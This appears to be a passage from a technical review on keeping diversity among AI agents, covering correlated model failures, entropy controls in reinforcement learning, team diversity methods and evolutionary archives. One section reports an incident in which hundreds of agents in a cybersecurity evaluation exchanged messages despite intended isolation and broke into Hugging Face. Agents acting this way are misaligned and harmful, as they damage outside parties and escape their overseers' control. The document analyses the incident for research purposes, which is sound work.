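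Ghanem proposes measuring independence separately for each pair of systems. Suppose one model writes code with a security flaw in 10% of tasks, and a second model misses 20% of flaws that researchers planted in test programs. If the two were independent, 2% of tasks would end with an undetected flaw. If the second model misses 60% of the first model's own flaws, the figure is 6%. Dividing 6% by 2% gives a ratio of 3, whereas a ratio of 1 would indicate independence. As with the other measures, a high ratio could reflect flaws that are hard for any reviewer to find, so the planted flaws should be about as hard to find as the first model's own.

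Ghanem cites some direct evidence from an analysis of about 331,000 programs written by nine language models. It found that at least 62% of the programs had security vulnerabilities and that the models made broadly the same errors. However, Ghanem labels as a hypothesis the claim that models from one family fail together when they write, defend and attack the same software, and nobody has yet measured whether they do.

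An organisation that discovers a shared weakness may be able to fix only its own agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three settings by who governs the agents. If one organisation controls them all, it can replace or stop every affected agent. If several organisations have agreed on common rules, each depends on what those rules include, such as a duty to disclose which models they use. If the agents meet on the open internet without any central authority, an organisation may not know who runs the other agents, let alone which model they share. The framework analyses responsibilities and does not measure how often shared models cause failures.

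### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published reports on the incident in August. According to METR, about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined in.

The incident shows that many agents can take part in the same harmful action outside a simulation. It is much weaker evidence that they did so because they were alike. The agents were supposed to be isolated but exchanged messages, so some may have joined only because of what other agents had sent them. Those agents may have been conforming, or the messages may have contained information that made the attack easier. Because the agents influenced one another, their 700 decisions are also closer to one observation than to 700 independent ones.

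About 500 agents did not join, which may be due to chance differences in their outputs or to differences in their tasks or the messages they received. Without a comparison group of agents built on different models, it is impossible to tell from the share that joined whether a mixed population would have behaved differently.

A controlled test in a sealed simulation could separate these explanations by running four populations on the same task: copies of one model, with and without messages between agents, and a mixture of models, with and without messages. If many copies attacked even without messages, and fewer agents did so in the mixture, the shared model would be a likely cause. If attacks in both the copies and the mixture were rare without messages but common with them, blocking messages would probably help more than changing the models. The models in the mixture would need to be similarly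 capable, since a weaker model might stay out of an attack only because it could not carry one out.

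## Entropy controls and diversity targets in reinforcement learning

Developers can protect diversity while agents are still learning. Some methods keep each agent's choices random enough that it goes on trying alternatives. Others train the members of a team to respond differently to the same situation. In both cases, developers have to decide how much variety to keep.

### Why rewards narrow a policy

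Suppose an agent has three ways to do a task. A and B always succeed and earn 1, while C always fails and earns 0. The agent currently chooses A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%. Its entropy is 0.90, equivalent to 2.45 equally likely actions.

Many algorithms compare each reward with the current average, here 0.9. The difference is the action's advantage: 0.1 for A and B, and −0.9 for C. In a standard policy-gradient update, each action's score changes on average by

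step size × probability × advantage.

With a large step size of 10, the scores of A, B and C change by 0.6, 0.3 and −0.9. A gains more than B only because the agent tries A more often. The new probabilities are 71%, 26% and 3%, so the agent is now less likely to choose B, even though B never fails.

Entropy falls to 0.69. About 98% of this drop reflects greater certainty of success, which is the goal of training. But the effective number of successful actions also falls, from 1.89 to 1.79. If B earned slightly less than A, the policy with the highest average reward would never use B.

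### Three ways to keep an agent exploring

A fixed entropy bonus adds α × entropy to the average reward, where the developer sets the weight α. The best policy then gives each action a probability proportional to exp(reward/α). With a target entropy, the developer instead chooses the amount of randomness, and software adjusts α to reach it. The reference penalty described earlier for preference training lowers the reward as the agent's policy moves away from an earlier one.

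The table shows how often the best policy under each control would choose a failing action. The bonus and the penalty both have a weight of 0.2, the target is the entropy of two equally likely actions (0.69), and the reference is the original policy.

| Rewards for A, B and C | Fixed bonus | Target entropy | Reference penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.3% | 0% | 0.1% |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0 | 23% | 0% | 6% |
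| 1, 0, 0 | 1% | 23% | 0.4% |

The effect of a fixed entropy bonus depends on the size of the task rewards. When the rewards shrink to a tenth, the agent loses little by failing compared with what it gains from the bonus, and it fails almost a quarter of the time. An entropy target avoids this problem, but the right target depends on how many actions are worth keeping. If the target assumes two good actions and only one works, the agent must still act as randomly as if both did.

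A reference penalty leaves A and B at their original odds of two to one, whereas an entropy bonus would make them equally likely. The penalty can therefore preserve only the variety the reference policy had.

*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to adjust the weight of the entropy bonus. When entropy is below a threshold, the method applies the bonus and raises its weight by a fixed amount for the next step. When entropy is at or above the threshold, it switches the bonus off and lowers the weight. The threshold acts as a soft floor on diversity; in their test, entropy fell sharply before it recovered.

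### Entropy and reward in language models

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks a model's final answer, typically to a mathematics or coding problem, and rewards the model if it is right. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that token entropy drops sharply early in such training unless developers intervene. They related a model's test score R to its entropy H by

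R = b − a × exp(H),

where a and b are constants fitted to the results. Since exp(H) is roughly the effective number of tokens the model chooses between, each equal reduction in that number brings an equal gain in score. The formula predicts that improvement stops at R = b − a, when entropy reaches zero.

A 2025 summary on Leon Ericsson's website describes tests of eleven models from four families. In the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, the models lost 73% of their entropy and made 76% of their eventual gain in score. A formula fitted to the first 36 steps predicted scores over the next 200 with a typical error of about 1%.

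The runs behind this close fit had no entropy controls, so the fit does not show that a model must lose entropy to improve. Jin and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model with the threshold set at its starting entropy. Its accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition kept rising and passed that of an uncontrolled model, which lost its entropy early and then levelled off. Across seven benchmarks, the rank correlation between entropy and average accuracy ranged from −0.89 to 0.63, so entropy was not a reliable guide to performance.

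Some of the variety lost in training is undesirable. *Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange* (2025) found that the early drop in entropy came with fewer badly formatted answers, less garbled or repetitive text, and less mixing of languages. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) cites work that improved performance by minimising entropy.

The harm from losing entropy may appear only when a model is later trained on a new task. In *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) report that models trained with their entropy controls performed better and could still learn in new environments afterwards. They also found that numerical precision significantly affects entropy. Two teams using the same algorithm at different precisions could therefore see different amounts of collapse.

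### Clipping and covariance

Training often makes several updates from one batch of answers. To keep these updates stable, many algorithms stop encouraging a change in a token's probability once the ratio of new to old probability leaves the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, where ε is usually 0.2.

*DAPO* (2025) points out that this range restricts unlikely tokens much more than likely ones. A token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before the limit applies, while the limit for a token at 0.9 would be 1.08, which no probability can reach. DAPO therefore raises the upper limit and leaves the lower one unchanged. If an unlikely token reached the limit in ten successive batches, its probability would rise from 0.01 to 0.06 with an upper ε of 0.2, and to 0.12 with 0.28. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) notes that DAPO also drops the reference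 penalty to let the model explore more.

In the tests by Jin and colleagues, an upper ε of 0.28 prevented the collapse and increased entropy. Raising the lower ε to 0.28, which lets unlikely tokens become even less likely, produced the worst collapse. More updates per batch amplified the rise or fall in entropy. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, clipping changes entropy even when rewards are random and there is nothing to learn, with the upper limit lowering it and the lower limit raising it.

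Cui and colleagues looked for the tokens responsible for the loss. For a small update,

change in entropy ≈ −covariance(log-probability, change in score),

where the covariance is taken over the available tokens. Entropy falls when common tokens gain or rare ones lose. In the example with A, B and C, the formula predicts a drop of 0.24. The actual drop was 0.21, and the two would be closer with a smaller step.

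A few tokens contribute most of the covariance, so the researchers restricted only those. Their Clip-Cov method removes a small share of high-covariance tokens from the update. KL-Cov keeps them but penalises large changes in their probabilities. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) applied KL-Cov to the top 0.02% of tokens.

The table gives average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks, calculated from results in *Recipe* (2025), a page about the method in the documentation of the training library verl. The baseline, GRPO, compares each answer's reward with the rewards of other answers to the same question.

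| Training method | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 39.1 | 45.2 |
| GRPO with a higher upper limit | 39.8 | 46.5 |
| Clip-Cov | 41.7 | 50.6 |
| KL-Cov | 41.1 | 51.6 |

The published averages differ from these plain averages by up to 1.3 points and put KL-Cov ahead for both models. Clip-Cov scored below GRPO on AMC with both models, although the page describes improvements on every benchmark. The gains for the larger model are still substantial. Once GRPO's entropy had levelled off, entropy under KL-Cov was more than ten times higher.

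Targeting a few tokens does not guarantee stable training. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) describes a Clip-Cov run in which a seven-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from about 61% to 0.2% within 400 steps. Its responses grew until they reached the length limit, and almost none gave a final answer in the required format. Nearly every attempt then failed, so the rewards were almost all the same and the model had little to learn from.

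### Rewarding success in any of several attempts

Developers can also sample k answers and reward the group if at least one is right, instead of rewarding each answer separately.

Suppose strategy A solves 70% of a set of problems, strategy B solves the other 30%, and the agent cannot tell which kind of problem it faces. If it gets one attempt per problem, it should always choose A. If it is rewarded when at least one of two independent attempts succeeds, the best policy is to choose A 70% of the time and B 30%. This policy solves 79% of problems in two attempts, compared with 70% for always choosing A, but each single attempt succeeds only 58% of the time.

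Unlike an entropy bonus, an objective that rewards at least one success in k attempts gives no credit for an action that never works. It also gives no reason to keep two methods that solve the same problems. If each independent attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, however many methods contribute to p. The objective preserves alternatives to guard against failure, so it may not preserve the variety that a creative task needs.

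### Whether training narrows what a model can solve

Pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k attempts, is central to a dispute about what reinforcement learning teaches. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Yu and colleagues, found that current reinforcement learning mainly makes a model more likely to produce solutions that its base model could already reach. The trained model may solve fewer problems than the base model when both are allowed many attempts.

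Yu and colleagues tested six training methods on two Qwen2.5 models. They also grouped the correct solutions to a set of problems by strategy and expressed the effective number of strategies as a percentage of the base model's. A language model judged whether the reasoning was valid, and people checked the grouping. The table shows some of the results, with accuracy measured on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

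| Model and training | One answer | Any of 64 answers | Strategies retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, base | 48.6% | 92.8% | 100% |
| 3B, GRPO | 63.8% | 93.0% | 94.2% |
| 3B, KL-Cov | 62.6% | 93.6% | 94.8% |
| 3B, GTPO | 61.0% | 85.6% | 83.7% |
| 7B, base | 36.0% | 94.8% | 100% |
| 7B, GRPO | 71.8% | 93.0% | 89.6% |
| 7B, EP-GRPO | 73.2% | 94.8% | 96.2% |
| 7B, GTPO | 71.0% | 89.6% | 85.9% |

All the trained models in the comparison retained fewer strategies than their base model, but they could not always solve fewer problems. Four of the six methods raised pass@64 for the smaller model, by one to four problems, and none raised it for the larger one. Yu and colleagues trained each model only once, so changes this small are weak evidence of a real effect.

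The large gains with one answer and the nearly unchanged pass@64 fit the view that this training mostly makes existing solutions more likely. Accuracy with one answer can hide a loss of diversity. GTPO drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet its accuracy with one answer was almost the same as GRPO's. With 64 answers, it solved 37 fewer problems than GRPO on the smaller model and 17 fewer on the larger. Copies of a model trained with GTPO would therefore gain less from extra attempts than copies of one trained with GRPO.

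The results don't rule out the opposite view, that longer training with better exploration can teach new solutions. Each run made only one pass through 8,000 training problems. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), which studied prolonged training, found that DAPO's higher upper limit helped retain entropy. Failure in 64 attempts also doesn't prove that a problem was beyond the base model. If the model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average, 64 attempts have only a 6% chance of including a success. A problem can also be wrongly counted as within the model's ability, because a program that checks only the final answer will accept a lucky guess.

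Yu and colleagues also found that token entropy was higher in failed answers than in successful ones for all twelve models they compared, although two of the differences were within the margin of error. Raising total entropy may therefore keep a model uncertain without preserving useful alternatives.

### Why teams with shared parameters act alike

Entropy measures how random a single policy is, so it cannot show whether a team has specialists. Two robots that each turn left half the time and right half the time have identical policies with high entropy. If one robot always turns left and the other always turns right, each policy has zero entropy, but together the robots cover both directions.

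Developers often train a whole team of agents with one neural network, a practice called parameter sharing. Every agent's experience improves the same policy, so the team learns common skills quickly. However, agents that receive the same observation have the same probability of taking each action. If four agents start in the same place with food in four directions, they will tend to go the same way.

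Adding each agent's ID number to its observations lets a shared network learn a different role for each agent, though training may not produce those roles. Giving each agent its own network removes the constraint of shared weights, but every agent then has to learn the common skills for itself. The agents may still converge on one strategy if it is easy to find and earns a reasonable reward.

### Diversity Control

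Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok (2024), in *Controlling Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, combine the two approaches in a method called Diversity Control. It works as follows:

1. A shared network proposes an action for each observation, and a separate network for each agent proposes a deviation from it.
2. Software calculates the System Neural Diversity of the deviations, which is the average distance between pairs of agents, using observations from recent training.
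3. It divides the desired diversity by this measured value and multiplies every deviation by the result.
4. Each agent adds its rescaled deviation to the shared action.

Suppose two delivery robots spend half their time in the open and half near obstacles, and the shared network always proposes a speed of 1 metre per second. In the open, neither robot deviates from this speed. Near obstacles, one deviates by +0.1 and the other by −0.3, so their speeds differ by 0.4 there and by 0.2 on average. If the target for the average difference is 0.4, the software doubles the deviations. The robots then travel at 1.2 and 0.4 metres per second near obstacles, and both still travel at 1 metre per second in the open.

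Scaling the deviations reaches the target because the shared action is the same for both robots, so it cancels when one speed is subtracted from the other. Doubling the deviations therefore doubles every distance and their average. In practice, the software smooths its measurement over successive batches, which makes training steadier but can let diversity overshoot the target for a while. The scaling factor stays fixed after training.

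Diversity Control leaves the reward unchanged, whereas a diversity bonus may lead agents to give up reward to be different. But Diversity Control can still exclude the best policies. When both agents had to reach the same goal, a diversity target of 0 worked best. At a target of 1, only one agent reached the goal, because the other had to behave differently.

The method can hold diversity at a set value or enforce only a minimum. To hold a set value, the software rescales the deviations whenever they are too small or too large, which is useful for experiments that compare exact levels of diversity. With a minimum, it rescales them only when diversity is too low, so agents may become more varied if that earns more reward. A minimum is usually the safer choice when the developer knows only that some variety is necessary.

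The method requires continuous actions, such as forces or speeds. Language-model agents choose among separate tokens, so they cannot use it in this form.

In a game of tag, Bettini and colleagues trained two chasers with separate deviations and no diversity target. The chasers settled at a diversity of 0.3 and just ran after their opponent. With a target of 0.6, they learned to cut off its escape routes and earned almost twice the reward. But four agents that had to push one package learned fastest with targets of 0 and 0.1.

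### Team play, sparse rewards and disruption

*The impact of behavioral diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok, 2024), a follow-up by the same researchers, tested the method in simulated soccer. Teams trained against scripted opponents that grew stronger over time. A score of 1 meant the trained team scored in every match, and −1 meant its opponents did.

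In two-a-side matches without kicking, a diversity of 0.2 worked better than 0.1 or 0.5. With kicking, 0.75 worked best, so a good target for one version would have been poor for the other. In five-a-side matches without kicking, teams with controlled diversity scored about 1 on average, compared with 0.75 for teams with one shared policy. Some of the varied teams developed a goalkeeper, although all players were physically identical. In the harder version with kicking, teams with no diversity limit became extremely varied and failed to learn the task.

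The researchers then matched the best varied team against the best uniform one, and the varied team won 50.6% of 10,000 matches. The uniform team may have won fewer than the other 49.4%, because matches could end without a goal. Both teams had scored about 1, the top score, against the scripted opponents. Since a uniform team could do this well and each setting had only three training runs, the average gap of 0.25 may partly reflect how reliably each method found a good strategy.

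In the sparse-reward test, four agents started where four corridors met and earned a reward only when they reached food at the far end of a corridor. The longest corridor was three times the length of the shortest. The researchers set a minimum level of diversity instead of an exact value. Only teams with high minimums found all four food sources, and those with a minimum of at least 2 also learned much faster. Giving agents with a shared policy their own numbers helped, but these agents still learned more slowly and earned less.

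A test of repeated disruption required two linked agents of different sizes to pass through two gaps. A team with separate policies and a team with a shared policy both learned to do this while the gaps were wide. After 100 rounds of training, one gap became too narrow for the larger agent, and both teams' success rates fell to about 50%. The team with separate policies then learned to send the larger agent through the wider gap. Its performance did not change when the other gap widened at round 700 or narrowed again at round 900. After the second narrowing, the team with a shared policy failed as often as it had after the first.

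This is evidence that separate policies can retain a skill that a team does not currently need. The test does not support using a diversity target, because the researchers left diversity unconstrained. The agents' different sizes also favoured separate policies. In a stronger comparison, the shared policy's input would indicate which agent was larger.

### Choosing a target

A diversity target has no natural value, so Bettini and colleagues suggest first training agents without a constraint to find the usual range of diversity, then trying several targets. In a navigation task where two agents had different goals, performance improved as the target rose, but training became unstable at a target of 1.5. The agents could no longer act alike where they needed to, so they never learned from those situations.

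The range of possible actions limits how diverse a team can be. If robots can travel at 0 to 2 metres per second, the speeds of two robots can differ by at most 2. For four robots, the highest average difference between pairs is 1.33, reached when two are stopped and two are at full speed. Two robots could therefore meet a diversity floor of 1.5, but four could not.

The researchers also outline an automatic search, which trains several teams at one diversity target, measures a chosen result, adjusts the target and repeats. If diversity is meant to help a team keep working after it loses a member, for example, the search should measure performance with one member removed. The final test should use disruptions that were not part of the search. The search can take a lot of computation, since every target needs several training runs.

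The right amount of entropy may also change during training. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) adjusts the clipping limits over time so that a model's entropy can follow a schedule instead of staying at one level. A developer might allow more exploration early on and less once the agents have found several good strategies.

### When useless variation meets the target

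Agents can meet a diversity target without becoming usefully different. Suppose two delivery robots cannot exceed 2 metres per second, but their policies output speeds of 3 and 5. The measured distance between the policies is 2, although both robots travel at the same speed. Bettini and colleagues discourage this with a penalty for actions outside the possible range.

Agents can also vary their behaviour where it does no good. In the task with a shared goal, agents that had to differ did so far from the goal and behaved more alike near it. This was a sensible way to limit the damage, but the same freedom could let a team meet a diversity floor in harmless situations and still act identically in an emergency. Applying the floor only to emergencies would prevent this.

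Language models have many more ways to vary their output without adding anything useful. A model can meet an entropy target with synonyms, changes of format or a wider range of wrong answers. Counting strategies only among correct answers, as Yu and colleagues did, excludes most of this variation. But two different proofs may rest on the same mistaken assumption if the checker tests only the final answer.

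Developers who use a diversity floor as a safeguard should therefore test whether raising it reduces joint failures on new cases. If it increases measured diversity without reducing those failures, it has not provided the protection they wanted.

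## Archives, islands and separate training data in evolving populations

Evolutionary algorithms can improve a population without changing any model's weights. They score its members, copy the better ones with changes (mutations) and discard the worse ones. In many recent systems, the members are programs and a language model writes the mutations. This selection can reduce variety quickly, because the descendants of one slightly better program may fill the population before other lineages have time to improve.

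### How a small lead takes over

Suppose a population contains eight programs, two for each of four designs. In every generation, the algorithm keeps the four highest-scoring programs and replaces the rest with copies of them. Design A starts at 52 and gains one point per generation up to its limit of 55. Design B stays at 51 and design D at 49. Design C starts at 50 and must first be reorganised, which lowers its score to 47, but it then gains five points per generation. The table compares this procedure with one that reserves two places for each design.

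| Generation | Population without protection | Best score | C's score with reserved places | Best score with reserved places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 each of A, B, C, D | 52 | 50 | 52 |
| 1 | 4 A, 4 B | 53 | 47 | 53 |
| 2 | 8 A | 54 | 52 | 54 |
| 3 | 8 A | 55 | 57 | 57 |
| 4 | 8 A | 55 | 62 | 62 |

Without protection, a two-point deficit eliminates C at the first selection, and the search stops improving at 55.

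Gentler selection only delays the takeover. If a program's chance of being copied is proportional to its score, and one design scores 10% more than the rest, the ratio of that design's copies to all other programs grows by a factor of 1.1 each generation. A design that starts as a tenth of a large population reaches half after about 23 generations and 90% after about 46.

Copying removes variety even when all scores are equal. If each of eight agents copies a random member of the previous generation, any two agents have a 7/8 chance of having different parents. After ten generations, any two agents have a 26% chance of descending from different founders.

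Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, observe that evolutionary algorithms tend to settle early on one or a few good solutions, even with common remedies such as more mutation when progress stalls. They call a problem deceptive if the route to the best solution passes through worse ones.

### MAP-Elites

Mouret and Clune's algorithm, MAP-Elites, makes solutions compete only with others that have similar features. The user chooses a performance measure, such as a robot's speed, and a few features, such as its height and weight. Dividing each feature's range into intervals produces a grid. The algorithm then works as follows:

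1. Generate random solutions, measure their performance and features, and place each in the matching cell. If several belong in one cell, keep the best.
2. Pick a random occupant of the grid and make a changed copy of it.
3. Measure the copy's performance and features.
4. Place the copy in the matching cell if that cell is empty or the copy outperforms the occupant. Otherwise, discard it.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out.

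In MAP-Elites, a fast, heavy robot cannot displace a slow, light one because the two occupy different cells, so the slow one can still be a parent. Its modified copies may be the best solutions for distant cells. Mouret and Clune cite an experiment in which MAP-Elites found better solutions for each cell than separate searches did. They describe their own experimental data as preliminary.

An older method, novelty search, ignores performance and selects only for behaviour unlike what came before. It can beat selection for performance on deceptive problems, but it works poorly when the space of possible behaviours is very large.

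MAP-Elites protects variety only in the chosen features. One lineage can still take over the grid if its variants win in every cell. Vassiliades and Mouret (2018), in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, argue that the best solutions for different cells are likely to have much in common and occupy a small part of the space of possible designs. If so, a grid full of different behaviours may offer little protection against a design flaw that its solutions share.

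### Islands, filters and neglected parents

An island model divides the population into groups that evolve separately and occasionally exchange members. Until the next exchange, a new best member can take over only its own island. In *AdaEvolve* (2026), a system that evolves programs with a language model, each island sends its best programs to the next island in a ring. If five islands exchanged programs every ten generations, a program that outcompeted the rest on every island would reach the last one after 40 generations. This delay gives other lineages time to improve, but it doesn't protect them permanently.

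Some systems add further protection. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) stops each island's best program from migrating. *CUCo* (2026) starts every island from a different program and keeps a shared MAP-Elites archive, where a type of program may survive after it has been outcompeted on every island.

A novelty filter rejects near-duplicates before the system evaluates them. ShinkaEvolve compares the embedding of each new program with those already on the island. If the highest similarity exceeds 0.95, a language model judges whether the program is meaningfully different. This second check is useful because a one-character correction can change what a program does but barely change its embedding.

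Embeddings can also miss that two differently written programs compute the same thing. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026) measures a solution's novelty by its distance from the nearest earlier one, and for some tasks it compares the solutions' outputs on fixed inputs. A filter based on outputs would mark the two programs as duplicates.

Keeping weaker programs is useful only if the search sometimes builds on them. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code, has a rule for this. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, choose each parent with a probability proportional to

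1/(1 + exp(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + children),

where the score is the share of test tasks solved, and only children that can still edit code count. An agent that solves 50% of the tasks and has nine such children has a weight of 0.05. One that solves 30% and has none has a weight of 0.12, so the search is more than twice as likely to choose it. The second factor favours neglected agents, whether or not they are unusual. Two near-identical agents without children would both receive the full bonus.

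### What the archive adds in the Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one agent and archives every descendant that can still edit code. Zhang and colleagues ran it for 80 iterations on SWE-bench, a set of repair tasks from real software projects, and Polyglot, a set of programming tasks in several languages. They also tested versions with other rules for choosing parents.

| Choice of parent | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
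|---|---|---|
| Any archived agent, by the formula above | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Always the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Starting agent, for comparison | 20.0% | 14.0% |

Most of the archive's benefit doesn't depend on diversity. On SWE-bench, being able to return to the best agent after a bad change accounts for 16.7 points, the difference between the second and third rows. Branching from other agents, the part that does depend on diversity, adds another 10.3 points.

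The path to the best SWE-bench agent included two agents that scored lower than their parents. A rule that always chose the highest-scoring agent so far would have abandoned that path, at least for a time.

The evidence is thin. Zhang and colleagues report repeat runs only for the full system on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The 8-point gap on Polyglot is four tasks out of 50. The scores also come from the tasks used to guide the search, which favours agents that happened to do well on them. The best agent scored 38.0% on those Polyglot tasks but 30.7% on the whole benchmark, while the starting agent's score barely changed. A fairer comparison would test the best agent from each version on tasks not used in the search.

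All the agents in a run used the same frozen language models, so the archive preserved different tools and ways of working but not different underlying knowledge. The comparisons measure the best agent's score, so they do not show whether the archived agents fail on different tasks, as members of a review panel would need to.

Two later systems change other parts of the search. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by a measure of whole clades, each consisting of an ancestor and all its descendants. A mediocre agent could therefore be rated highly if its descendants perform well. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), the Hyperagents system can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine could not change how it maintained its archive or chose parents. A system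 able to change those rules could improve them, but it could also remove the ones that preserve variety.

### Evidence from systems that evolve programs

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve searches for algorithms whose results a computer can score (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025, *AlphaEvolve*). It draws a parent and other earlier programs from a database, prompts a language model for changes, tests the result and adds promising programs to the database. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), the database can use islands or MAP-Elites, with features such as program length and complexity.

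AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement for such matrices in 56 years. This result came from the whole system, including its language models and automatic tests. Novikov and colleagues found that stronger language models gave better results, but that comparison doesn't show how much a varied database contributed.

ShinkaEvolve more directly tests how to choose which program to modify, using the problem of packing 26 circles into a square to maximize the sum of their radii. Always modifying the best program worked well at first but soon stopped helping. Choosing programs by a rule much like the Darwin Gödel Machine's kept producing improvements. Always modifying the original program did worst.

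In a separate test, the embedding filter improved results substantially over no filter, and the language-model judge added only a little. These tests support the parent rule and the filter, but they do not isolate the effect of the islands. Lange and colleagues plot the results only for circle packing, so the size of the benefit on other problems is unclear.

Using several language models to write the mutations also helped. Using them equally often gave a moderate gain over one model, and shifting towards those that produced improvements gave a larger gain. The paper describes this further advantage as significant in its text but uses the word "slightly" in its figure caption. *DEI* (2026) extends the idea by using different models in a distributed search for both quality and diversity.

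These methods do not guarantee a new approach. When ShinkaEvolve started from strong solutions to ten programming-contest problems, it raised the average score by about 2.3%, but its programs stayed close to the originals. All of its islands start from the same program, and its filter for near-duplicates can accept a program that uses the same algorithm as an earlier one.

*AdaEvolve* adjusts the amount of exploration during the search. Each island explores with probability

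0.1 + 0.6/(1 + √G),

where G is a running average of squared proportional improvements (the full formula adds a small constant to G). In theory, an island explores less while it is improving. But even an island that improved by 10% at every step would have √G = 0.1 and explore 65% of the time, barely less than the 70% of an island that had stopped improving. The published formula therefore adapts very little unless improvements are unusually large.

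The same system creates a new island when G is 0.02 or less on every island. An island needs steady gains of about 14% per step to stay above that threshold, so most mature searches would count as stagnant. *AdaEvolve* beat open-source alternatives across 185 problems, but that result combines the effects of exploration, islands, the allocation of computing time and a language model that suggests new tactics. *CodeEvolve* (2025), which also uses islands, outperformed ShinkaEvolve and another open-source system on six of nine problems with matched budgets, but that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of islands either.

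### Training copies on different data

A developer can also turn copies of one language model into different agents by training each on its own answers. Subramaniam, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Multiagent Finetuning*, used three generators, which give first answers, and three critics, which revise them. Each round of training works as follows:

1. The generators answer a set of questions. The critics then read summaries of the other agents' answers and write new ones. The majority's final answer serves as the correct one, so the method needs no answer key.
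2. Each generator trains only on its own first answers that match the majority's final answer.
3. Each critic trains on sequences of answers that end with the majority's answer. Some begin with a wrong answer and others with a right one, in a proportion that the developer sets.
4. The trained agents produce the data for the next round.

The table shows accuracy on 500 competition mathematics problems after one round. In the first column, all the agents in the debate use the same fine-tuned model.

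| Base model | One fine-tuned model | Separate generators, no critics | Separate generators and critics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 56.8% | 50.8% | 60.6% |
| Phi-3 | 56.8% | 56.6% | 58.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 19.2% | 19.0% | 22.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.4% | 50.5% | 57.4% |

The full method beat the single fine-tuned model for all four base models, both on these problems and on two easier sets. Most of the twelve gaps are less than twice the standard errors of the scores, so few would be convincing alone, but all twelve favour the full method.

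Training the generators on separate data does not explain the gain. Without critics, the separately trained generators did slightly worse than the single model in three of the four mathematics comparisons and much worse in the fourth. The critics, or their combination with varied generators, seem to matter more. A cleaner test, which the study's ablation table doesn't include, would train one shared generator and one shared critic on the pooled data.

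The advantage grew with further rounds. After five, Phi-3 reached 66.0% and Mistral 28.2%, while the single model's accuracy levelled off after the first round and then fell. Subramaniam and colleagues also measured response diversity as the distance between the embeddings of responses that agreed with the majority. This distance stayed about the same for the separately trained agents but dropped sharply for the single model. The separately trained agents also assigned increasingly low probability to one another's responses, a further sign that they had diverged.

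Raising the single model's sampling temperature to 2 did not match these results, and neither did giving each agent an ID and a description of its role. With Llama 3, accuracy with the IDs was 50.8%, compared with 57.4% for the full method. The IDs left accuracy about the same as in ordinary debate, where agents revise their answers after reading one another's.

Subramaniam and colleagues offer a simple model of how specialisation could arise. An agent has a skill level for each of three topics. In each round, it multiplies each skill by one plus that skill's share of the total, then rescales the skills to add up to 1. An agent that starts with skills of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 has 0.56, 0.22 and 0.22 after five rounds. This is the same kind of takeover as in an evolving population, but it happens inside each agent, and different topics may become dominant in different agents.

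However, nothing in the model makes the agents choose different topics. If three agents each specialise in one of three topics at random, they cover all three only 22% of the time. Copies of a base model that is strongest in algebra may all specialise in algebra.

Another risk of training on majority answers is that if most agents share a misconception, the method trains all of them on the wrong answer as if it were correct. Subramaniam and colleagues measured diversity by how often agents agreed with the majority, and this measure also held steady over the rounds. But this result does not show that the agents' errors became more independent.

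### The price of keeping alternatives

Protecting variety means using evaluations on programs that may never be useful. In the example with four designs, half of the evaluations went to B and D when variety was protected, and neither design improved. If C had never improved either, three-quarters of the evaluations would have produced nothing.

This matters most when evaluation takes a lot of computing time. AlphaEvolve can spend about 100 compute-hours evaluating one program. To save time, it can test programs on easy cases first and drop those that do poorly. But dropping programs early conflicts with protecting them, since a minimum score of 48 would have eliminated C just before it started to improve.

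The Darwin Gödel Machine also tests agents in stages on SWE-bench, starting with 10 tasks and giving the strongest agents up to 200. One run still took about two weeks, and nearly half the agents it generated could no longer edit code. *LLM-Guided Evolutionary Search for Algebraic T-Count Optimization* (2026) saves time by restarting two of its three islands from partly finished solutions that the system has already checked. The third island always begins the task from scratch.

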